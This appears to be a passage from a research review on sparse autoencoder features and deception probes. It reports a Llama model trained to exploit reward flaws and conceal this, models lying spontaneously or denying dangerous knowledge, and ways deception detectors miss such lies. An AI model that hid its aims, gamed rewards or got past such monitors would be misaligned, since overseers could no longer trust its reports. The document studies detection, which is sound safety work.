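An independent researcher compared 3,573 pairs of replies for a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. The replies in each pair ended the same conversation, but one concealed the model's aim and the other confessed it. When the researcher averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of the reply, 43 features were more active for concealment than for confession. The differences disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation.

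The 43 features passed a strict significance test. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, so thousands could pass by luck at the usual 5 percent level. The researcher therefore divided 0.05 by the number of features, which gives a threshold of about 0.00000076. One feature on the published list has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is too high to qualify, so the count may be slightly off.

Averaging over whole conversations loses the signal because it includes the tokens before the reply, which are identical in both versions. A language model reads from left to right, so its activity on those tokens can't depend on which reply follows. If the reply takes up 100 of 1,000 tokens, averaging over all of them shrinks the difference in average activity to a tenth of its size. The published code also compares the two groups without matching the pairs, so differences between conversations add noise.

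Averaging can also silence a feature. The researcher averaged the model's activity first, then ran the autoencoder on the average. Suppose a feature has an offset of −1.2. The product of its weights and the activity is 3.2 on 10 of 100 tokens and zero on the rest, so the feature fires at 2.0 on those ten tokens. But the average product is only 0.32, which is less than 1.2, so the feature doesn't fire on the averaged activity. Gupta and colleagues warn that averaging over even a single reply can hide a lie if most of the reply is honest.

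So researchers who report that a feature was "silent" during a lie should say where they looked and whether they averaged activations before or after running the autoencoder. Taking the highest activation in the reply avoids the averaging problem, but it makes false alarms more likely in longer replies.

The 43 features don't necessarily track the act of deceiving. According to the published code, the researcher ran each reply through the model without the question it answered, so the model was reading a finished text, not deciding what to conceal. One of the features often fires on stock phrases like "As an AI language model", and another on openings like "That's an excellent question". These phrases are common in both evasive and honest replies, so the features may be responding to style rather than concealment.

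The researcher ran the same replies through the original Llama model, which had not learned to conceal this aim. The feature for "excellent question" showed about half the difference in that model, which suggests that part of the difference comes from the wording alone. Another feature showed almost no difference in the original model, so it is a better candidate for something the training introduced. Even that feature still needs testing on honest replies with the same evasive wording.

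### Scripted and spontaneous lies

Researchers often study scripted lies because they are easy to produce and label. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses the term "deception-associated features" for sparse autoencoder features that are active under truthful instructions and nearly silent under deceptive ones, or the reverse. But the two conditions differ in their instructions as well as their answers, so a feature that detects an instruction to lie would show the same pattern.

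*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed cases, the model was told to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous cases, it had a reason to deceive but no instruction to, and another language model judged whether it had deceived. Luikham trained probes on each kind and measured their balanced accuracy, which is 50 percent for guessing.

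| Training examples | Test examples | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, replies | Instructed, replies | 100% |
| Spontaneous, replies | Instructed, replies | 98% |
| Spontaneous, replies | Spontaneous, replies | 93% |
| Instructed, last token of the prompt | Spontaneous, replies | 89% |
| Spontaneous, last token of the prompt | Spontaneous, last token of the prompt | 53% |

Instructed and spontaneous lies have something in common, since probes trained on one kind work fairly well on the other. But the perfect score on instructed lies overstates how well a probe would do on spontaneous ones. The gap was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of lie. A probe trained on instructed lies correctly classified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions.

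The last row again shows that token position matters. Just before the reply, the probe could barely predict whether the model would deceive spontaneously. The model may not have decided to lie by then, or it may represent its choice in a form that this kind of probe can't read. In either case, a feature that is inactive at the end of the prompt could still fire once the false statement appears.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found an even larger gap between types of lie. In one configuration, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.84 when the model had instructions to convince the user of something false about itself, but only 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the false denials as less deceptive than the honest answers. Perhaps the denials resembled the polite refusals that a probe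 learns to treat as honest.

A new probe trained on half of those denials scored 0.95 on the other half, using the model's activity after a follow-up question. The model's activity therefore contained the information, but the original probe detected something else. In a separate comparison, probes on sparse autoencoder features did about as well as probes on the model's raw activity, so using an autoencoder didn't solve the problem.

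### Deciding whether the model deceived

Spontaneous lies are the most useful cases for this test but also the hardest to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives three reasons a false answer may not be a lie. The answer may be a learned reflex, as when a model has been trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model may be playing a character. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes, in which case the false answer is a mistake.

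The Secret Agenda game is an example of the second problem. Its prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", and bluffing is part of the game. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction prevents them from drawing conclusions about spontaneous deception. A feature for deceiving users may be working correctly if it does not activate during a bluff.

Better records of the model's beliefs help with the third problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first asked models each question neutrally, then asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions. Even so, about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases with fuller information. With that many doubtful labels, a feature that accurately tracks the act of deceiving could appear to miss many lies.

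The test would be easier with a narrower name, such as "the model states something that contradicts a fact in its instructions." This name leaves out motive, and anyone with the transcript can check whether it applies. It covers the false battery life and the Secret Agenda lies, whether or not they count as deception. Smith and colleagues also point out that reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common inside a model, so a single "deception" feature may not exist.

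### A conclusion that depends on the label

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used deception features to interpret what a model says about its own consciousness. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. They steered features with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The model said it was conscious in 96 percent of trials when they suppressed these features and 16 percent when they amplified them.

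If the features make the model deceptive, suppressing them should make it more honest. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious, not when it claims to be. They don't conclude that the model is conscious. As further evidence for their suggestion, they report that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified.

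This argument holds only if the features represent the model's own act of deceiving. If they represent deception as a topic, fictional characters, or the idea of an AI hiding what it is, suppressing them could change the model's answer without making it more honest. A post on Habr, a technology blogging site, raises a similar objection, that the researchers may have disabled something other than deception. The paper's main text reports the effects of steering these features, but not when they fire without steering.

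The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that the features affect accuracy in general. But without a score for the unsteered model, it doesn't show whether suppression made the answers more truthful or amplification made them worse. A model can also repeat a misconception without lying, so a less accurate answer isn't necessarily a deceptive one.

Berg and colleagues checked some other explanations. Suppressing the features produced no claims of consciousness after prompts on other subjects, and it didn't make the model more willing to produce violent or sexual content. These results make it less likely that suppression simply removed the model's trained restrictions, but they don't establish what the features represent.

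The Secret Agenda experiments give a specific reason for doubt. Both teams steered a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", taken from the company Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B. When DeLeeuw and colleagues turned it down as far as it would go, the model still lied about which side it was on, so suppressing the feature evidently doesn't guarantee honesty, at least in a game.

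Recording when the features fire, without steering them, would be a better test of Berg and colleagues' interpretation. Researchers could first check that the features fire on known lies but not on honest talk about deception. They could then compare the model's denial of consciousness with an honest denial in similar words, such as "I don't have a physical body". If the features fire equally on both, they probably respond to denials or to talk about being an AI. If they fire on known lies and on the denial of consciousness but not on the honest denial, the case for Berg and colleagues' interpretation would be much stronger.

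That result would still need careful interpretation, because a feature can fire on an idea even when the model is denying it. Templeton and colleagues found that questions to Claude about itself activated features related to emotions and consciousness, and noted that the model might use an emotion feature to say that it has no emotions. A role-play feature could likewise fire when a model denies being conscious, because people often discuss AI consciousness in terms of pretending.

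## Does a match show that the model uses the concept?

Suppose a feature activates on every lie a model tells and on nothing else. It would detect lies very well, but the model might not need it in order to lie, because an autoencoder can learn features for patterns that the rest of the model does not use.

A feature could match its label perfectly and never affect the output, if its direction is at right angles to all the weights that later layers apply to the model's activity. Suppose a later part of the model applies weights u to the activity x, so that it receives u · x. A feature with activation f and direction d contributes f × (u · d) to that input, which is zero when d is at right angles to u, whatever the value of f.

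*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls such units features of the activations, as opposed to features of the model, which the model's own computations use. In the post's example, the activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An autoencoder with 500 features might learn one for each tiny segment of the curve, while the model processes the curve using a different set of directions. If the curve represented the time of day, one feature might be labelled "ten past four", and that label would predict the feature's activation very well.

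### Features in untrained networks

Researchers can check how much of a match comes from the text alone by analysing a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues made one by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. The autoencoder still found features that fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Bricken and colleagues couldn't find sensible labels for other features, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or typeset mathematics. They concluded that training gives the model's activity a richer structure than the tokens have by themselves.

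Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. It compares five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
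- the same, but with the trained token embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token at the input;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each embedding, so that the same token looks different every time.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on each version. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

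A network with random weights can't predict text, so it isn't using concepts to predict text. If its features can get high label scores, a high score alone can't show that a trained model uses a concept.

Random networks get these scores partly because they preserve patterns in their input. Write the input as x = Dz, where z lists the few things present in the text and each column of D is the direction for one of them. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The output is still a combination of the same few things, but with new directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. In simulations, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

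The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

Here p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. A feature that fires only on "file" has an H of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an H of 3. In the trained model, H increased from layer to layer, which suggests that features in later layers are more abstract. H tended to be lower in the random networks, but it was also high in the noise version, whose features had no meaning. A high H is therefore informative only when the label score is also good.

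This supports a reply in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the result. The reply points out that single-token features are the easiest to label, and that the three features from random networks sampled in the appendix were all single-token features. Another reply blames the evaluation method and predicts that features from random networks would be of much lower quality. Heap and colleagues object to using average label scores as proof that autoencoders find more in a trained model than in a random one, though they don't dispute that autoencoders can.

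As a control, researchers can search an untrained copy of the model for the feature that best matches the same concept. This matters most for labels that name a word, because almost any network could have a "file" feature, while random weights seem unlikely to produce one that distinguishes working code from code with a bug. Even if the untrained copy has no comparable match, later layers of the trained model may not use the feature.

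### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They first used artificial data in which each point combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

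They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, including three restricted kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, each feature's direction d stays at its random starting value.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the direction can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights w that determine when a feature fires stay random, and the autoencoder learns only the thresholds and directions.

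The table gives results for one design. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most predictive feature, where guessing would give 0.5. The editing test swaps feature values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
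|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o-mini also labeled 200 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to predict which texts activated each feature. Accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7.

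The soft-frozen autoencoder has an ordinary trained encoder, so it can still learn to fire on a recognisable concept. Its high score shows that a feature can have a good label even when the direction it adds to the reconstruction is mostly random. Labels fit much worse when the firing pattern itself was random, so label scores reflect something the encoder learned.

A "mostly random" direction can also be partly learned. If it has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value, 36 percent of its squared length can lie in a new direction, which could be meaningful. But this can't fully explain the scores, because a minimum similarity of 0.95 leaves only about 10 percent, and the autoencoder still scored 0.64 on concept detection and 0.68 on editing.

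Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. They present the results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general. Chanin audited SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found two of its measures unfit for use and the others noisier than researchers had assumed, which is another reason to be cautious about small gaps.

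The editing result also shows that a successful intervention can be weak evidence about any one feature. The test learns which features to swap, so it can find a useful combination even if none of the features has a clear meaning of its own.

### Removing and raising a single feature

Interventions on a single feature are more informative. If the feature's normal activation is f and the researcher sets it to c, the model's activity changes from x to

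x + (c − f) d

Ablation removes the feature by setting c to zero. If the output changes, it depended on the feature. Setting c to a high value shows what the feature can make the model do.

When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script feature, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. The effect was larger where the feature had been more active, and it persisted at about half the strongest activations they show. In one example, removing the feature improved the prediction of a full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value and gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and the model produced text that fit the feature's label. The autoencoder was not trained on these effects, so their agreement with the label is separate evidence that the label is right.

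When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They had named the feature from texts that activated it and tested it in conversations where it was inactive, so the experiment tested the name on new evidence. But activations this high never occur in normal use. The experiment shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on the feature for ordinary sentences about San Francisco.

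When Templeton and colleagues raised the code-error feature on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they forced the feature to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. When they raised the addition feature on code that didn't add, the model treated the code as if it did. A general change of topic explains these effects less easily than it explains talk about a bridge.

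### Swapping activations between inputs

Huang and colleagues used a stricter test in the second half of their audit of GPT-4's neuron labels. They took tasks that the model performed perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is", and replaced a neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year to the answer, the model should now output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task.

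They grouped 80,000 neurons by labels for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and used two tasks per concept. For each task, they swapped the activations of a growing share of the neurons, chosen either at random, by how well GPT-4's label fit the concept, or by how closely the neuron's activation followed the concept in the test inputs.

On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. The labels did better for numbers, but still far worse than choosing by activation. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons whose activation followed the concept most closely accounted for 80 percent of the effect. Activation was therefore a good guide to which neurons mattered, which is encouraging for activation checks, provided they use inputs from the task in question and not just a label based on a few top examples.

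However, activation helped predict effects on the model's behaviour only for groups of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

### Do better labels mean better steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with better label scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three open models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and steered with 100 labeled features from each. A language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept scores 0.

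They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, so the autoencoder with the better label score was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders (0.54) and disappeared in the least sparse.

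They then selected features that had a large effect on the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This raised the average steering score in Gemma 2 2B from 0.13 to 0.33, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The correlation between steering scores and label scores fell to 0.08, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

The study shows that a good average label score is a poor basis for choosing an autoencoder for steering. It does not show that features that steer well are hard to interpret, because it compares whole autoencoders, and after the selection it used new steering scores but the same label scores as before.

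### Large effects that don't fit the name

In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 that distinguished people and things the model could answer questions about correctly from ones it couldn't. Such a feature might help a model answer when it can do so correctly and decline when it can't. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) looked for such features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. The best one had an AUC of 0.814, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.731 to 0.898. Two simple probes scored 0.887 and 0.859, which wasn't significantly better.

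Steering with that one feature had no effect on whether the model declined appropriately. Removing 200 selected features had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than removing 200 random ones. On that evidence alone, the selected features would seem to control whether the model admits ignorance.

But when Claude checked the answers, it found that the model had become less accurate. For known subjects, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 percent, and correct ones fell from 8 percent to none. The intervention had made the model invent more answers rather than judge its own knowledge better. The model may also not have known the "known" subjects well, since it answered only 8 percent correctly to begin with. The comparison with random features showed that not just any 200 features would have the same effect, but Claude had to read the answers to find out what the effect was.

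Steering can also have the expected effect for a misleading reason. Ma and colleagues found that many supposed reasoning features respond to cue words. Suppose one of them only makes the model more likely to write "wait". After writing "wait", the model tends to check its previous step, so raising the feature's activation lengthens the reasoning and may improve the answer. The feature would still represent a word, not reasoning. A good control is to insert "wait" into the unsteered model's reasoning. If this adds as much length as steering does, the effect probably comes from the word.

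An intervention can even create a connection that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of illusion. In a minimal version, a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. The model's activity is x = a when the concept is present and x = −a when it is absent. Later layers use only the component along b, so the concept has no effect on the output.

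Now take the direction d = (a + b) / √2. Its reading, d · x, is 1/√2 when the concept is present and −1/√2 when it is absent, so it separates the two cases perfectly. Suppose a researcher takes an input with the concept and gives this direction the value it has without the concept. The activity becomes

a − √2 d = a − (a + b) = −b

Later layers read −1 instead of 0, so the output changes. The direction d passes both the activation test and the intervention, although the model never used the concept. One half of d, a, carries the information and the other half, b, affects the output, so testing them separately would reveal the problem.

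### When removing a feature changes nothing

If removing a feature doesn't change the model's output, the model may still use that feature, because another one may carry the same information. Suppose two features both indicate that a text is in Arabic, and later layers predict Arabic letters if either is active. Removing only one wouldn't change the prediction, even though removing both would ruin it. This kind of overlap is realistic, since several other features in Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder also fire on Arabic script.

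The test may also use the wrong task. Huang and colleagues suggest that a neuron in an early layer may detect a number while one in a middle layer compares two numbers, even if both are labeled "numerical values". Failure on a comparison task would be only weak evidence against the early neuron's label. They treat success on one task as strong evidence for a label and each failure as a reason to be somewhat less confident in it.

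If removing a feature has no effect, researchers should remove related features together, try other tasks, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random features. If removing a large group still has no effect on tasks that clearly need the concept, the model is much more likely to be relying on something else.

### What makes it a feature for one concept?

Researchers call a feature monosemantic if it has a single meaning, but they test this in different ways, and a feature can pass one test and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria in current use: the feature activates on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, it has a short description, it plays a single causal role, and it can't be split into smaller parts.

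The paper argues that only two conditions define a monosemantic feature. It must correspond to a single variable with a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence or qualities that make a feature easier for people to understand. On this view, the Arabic feature's high precision is evidence that it is monosemantic, but the feature's effect on predictions is more direct evidence.

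Specifying a level of detail helps with split features. A "San Francisco" feature may be a single unit when explaining how the model names a state, but too coarse when explaining how it recommends a neighbourhood. Two researchers can therefore disagree about the same feature without either being wrong, unless they say what they want to explain.

Someone who wants to detect deception can use a feature that tracks it accurately, even if the model never uses that feature. Whether the model uses it matters when someone makes a claim about how the model works or plans to change the model's behaviour by changing the feature.

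### Which results support which claim

| When the feature fires | What happens on intervention | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| On the concept, in varied texts | Not tested | The feature detects the concept. |
| On the concept | Removing it has no effect | It detects the concept. Whether the model uses it is open until group removals and other tasks. |
| On the concept | Only extreme values have the expected effect | Its direction can produce related output, but may not do so normally. |
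| On the concept | Removing it at normal strength impairs tasks that need the concept, and little else | The model uses the feature for the concept in those tasks. |
| On the concept | The output changes in some other way | It detects the concept, but the intervention doesn't control what the name suggests. |
| On a cue word or something else | Raising it produces the named behaviour | It can be used for steering, but needs a different name. |

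The code-error feature has good evidence of both kinds, since it activated as expected in several contrasts and had the expected effects when raised and lowered. But Templeton and colleagues report individual examples rather than success rates, and in one case the effect depended on the exact prompt. The evidence would be more convincing if we knew how often lowering the feature makes the model overlook a bug, and how often lowering an unrelated feature by the same amount has the same effect.
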